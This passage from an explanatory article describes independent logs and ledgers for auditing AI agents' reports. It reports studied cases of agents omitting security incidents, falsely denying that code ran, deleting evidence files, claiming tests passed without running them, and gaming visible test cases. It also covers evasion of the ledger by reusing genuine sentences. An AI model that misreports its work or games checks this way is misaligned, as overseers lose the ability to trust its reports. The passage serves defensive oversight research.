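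The models also overestimated how much independent support the record gave their answers. Each model labelled whether the passages it cited rested on anything besides the agent's own words. The three models overstated the share that did by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points, compared with a mechanical check of who wrote each passage. A reader can therefore understand a record well enough to explain a fault and still be a poor judge of whether the record is true.

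#### A ledger kept outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then added an independent record, which they call a ledger. A process that the harness can't control logs every message between the harness and the model, every program that starts and every file that changes. A simple program compares the ledger with the harness's record to find possible omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and possible fabrications, which appear only in the harness's record.

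The researchers fixed all the rules before collecting 84 new test runs with a different model, GPT-5.5. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It did report missing material in 15 unaltered records, but SWE-agent had in fact omitted that material. With only 84 clean records, the actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3.5 per cent.

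In an earlier test with five record formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. The false-alarm rate in that test is less informative, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exceptions after seeing the records. The comparison flagged one of the 115 clean records with all the exceptions applied, and 37 with only those named beforehand.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false passages that would go undetected. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A one-line change, which allowed each ledger entry to support only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. In another test, the stricter rule wrongly flagged two of 21 clean records.

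#### When the harness also deceives the model

A harness could change a failed test result to "passed" before the model receives it. The model might then report that the tests had passed, accurately repeating the result it received, and the message log would match its report. This is tampering because it puts a false result in the trusted record.

Dai and colleagues built such a harness. The ledger still exposed it because the ledger also recorded *exit codes*, the numbers that programs return when they finish. A test program's exit code shows whether its tests passed. The exit codes revealed the deception in all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to hide, and produced no false alarms in 14 honest runs. But an exit code can't reveal every change to a program's output, so a harness that altered the last output of a run, which never goes back to the model, could still go undetected.

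The ledger's operator also has to be honest. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the company that supplied the model had its own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger. Where no outside copy exists, an operator could rewrite the ledger without anyone noticing.

A log is also limited by what it covers. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) inserted faults into 120 artificial runs. They found that a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7 per cent of the faults, while fuller records that also covered the agent's memory revealed 98.3 per cent. Their design assumes that the harness can be trusted.

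### Reconciling a report with the logs

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a way to compare an agent's account with several logs. Separate programs record its tool calls, commands and file changes in a folder the agent can read but not edit. After the session, another program matches the steps the agent reported with the log entries. The agent may have invented any step that has no matching entry, and may have hidden any action that appears only in the logs.

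The program also compares the details. In one example, an agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region, but the request it sent was for Ashburn. This comparison shows what the agent did, but not whether it gave its real reasons. Other tools leave the final comparison to a person. *LEDGER* (2026), for instance, describes a tracer that runs alongside an agent and links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it, to help reviewers examine the original evidence.

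Independent logs have contradicted agents' statements about security incidents. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave agents routine data tasks in folders that contained a planted file with untrusted code. A monitor outside the agents' environment recorded every change to the files. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those 62 the agent's final report did not mention the security problem. In three of the 13 reports that did mention it, the agent denied that the code had run, but the logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

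The agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of the 62 trials, but they left most of this out of their final reports.

Inspecting the folder afterwards would not have been a reliable substitute for the log. The untrusted code left a marker file each time it ran, but agents deleted this file in six trials and overwrote it in four. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. The experiment used a single harness and only three trials per model in each of two conditions, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. Still, in the three false denials, an independent log clearly showed that the agent's report was false.

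### Claims of action and claims of outcome

A log of actions can directly refute a claim about an action. If the log covers every program the agent started and contains no test run, "I ran the tests" is false. But "the bug is fixed" is a claim about how the software now behaves, which the log doesn't measure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 62.7 per cent of the claims in agents' reports were about actions, 32.0 per cent about outcomes and 5.3 per cent about things the agent hadn't done.

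Suppose a website logs its users out after a few minutes, and a developer asks an agent to fix this and add the fix to an open pull request. An independent log records every program that starts, every exit code and every change to a file. According to the log, the agent read two files, edited one called session.py, searched the test files for the word "login" and uploaded its change to a branch of the repository. It never started a test program. Its report makes seven claims:

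| Claim | What the log contains | Result | Signal that would settle the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I edited session.py." | One change to that file | Supported | None needed |
| "I didn't change the payment code." | No changes to the payment files | Supported | None needed |
| "I ran the tests." | A search of the test files, but no test run | Refuted | None needed |
| "All the tests pass." | No test run | Open | The exit code from a trusted test run |
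| "The fix is in the pull request." | A successful upload to a branch | Open | The identifier of the pull request's latest change |
| "A time-zone error caused the problem." | The agent read the relevant code | Open | Whether undoing only the time-zone correction brings the problem back |
| "The login bug is fixed." | An edit, but no login attempt | Open | Whether a test user stays logged in for an hour |

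The log shows that the agent's claim "I ran the tests" is false, but it doesn't show whether all the tests pass. They might, but the agent had no grounds for saying so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a real session in which the agent reported that all tests passed after only searching the test files.

The log can support "I didn't change the payment code" only if it covers every way the agent could have changed those files. Likewise, it can refute "I ran the tests" only if it covers every way the agent could have run them. If the agent had started a script called check.sh, a log of its tool calls might show only that name, while a log of every program that ran would show whether the script ran the tests.

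#### Choosing the extra signal

Most of the missing signals in the table are a single yes or no, but producing them takes work, and their value depends on exactly what they measure. Somebody other than the agent should run the tests, using copies saved before the agent started, because the agent could have weakened the tests to make them pass. Keeping one test user logged in for an hour shows that the fix works for that user and browser, but the same problem could still occur on a phone.

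Agents often generalise from narrow checks. In one case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it was meant for. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it with the real program. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent should state the conditions of its test and what remains unchecked. Here the agent could have reported that the plugin started in the simulation but had not been tested with the real program.

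An overseer can also define success before the work begins. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, did this for a data service that stores files at several sites. A copying task succeeded if the file at the new site had the expected number of bytes within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session read the service's state every three seconds, and the agent's report had no effect on the verdict. If the file arrived late, the original task still counted as failed.

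The deadline matters because such a service may accept a request long before it finishes the work. In one set of 56 tasks, a checker who trusted the agents' reports would have accepted 21 tasks that had missed the deadline. A checker who read the service's state once, when the agent reported, would have accepted only one.

The byte count is a coarse signal, like the bank's total. A corrupted copy of the right length would pass, so an operator who cares about the contents has to add the file's hash to the condition. Orzechowski and colleagues designed the method for agents that make mistakes and did not test it against agents that try to evade it.

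An agent that knows the check in advance may produce work that passes it but fails in ordinary use. For each of ten building tasks, Wang and colleagues gave agents two example cases and judged the finished work on six hidden ones. Work that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. Developers should therefore withhold some of their good test cases until the agent has submitted its work.
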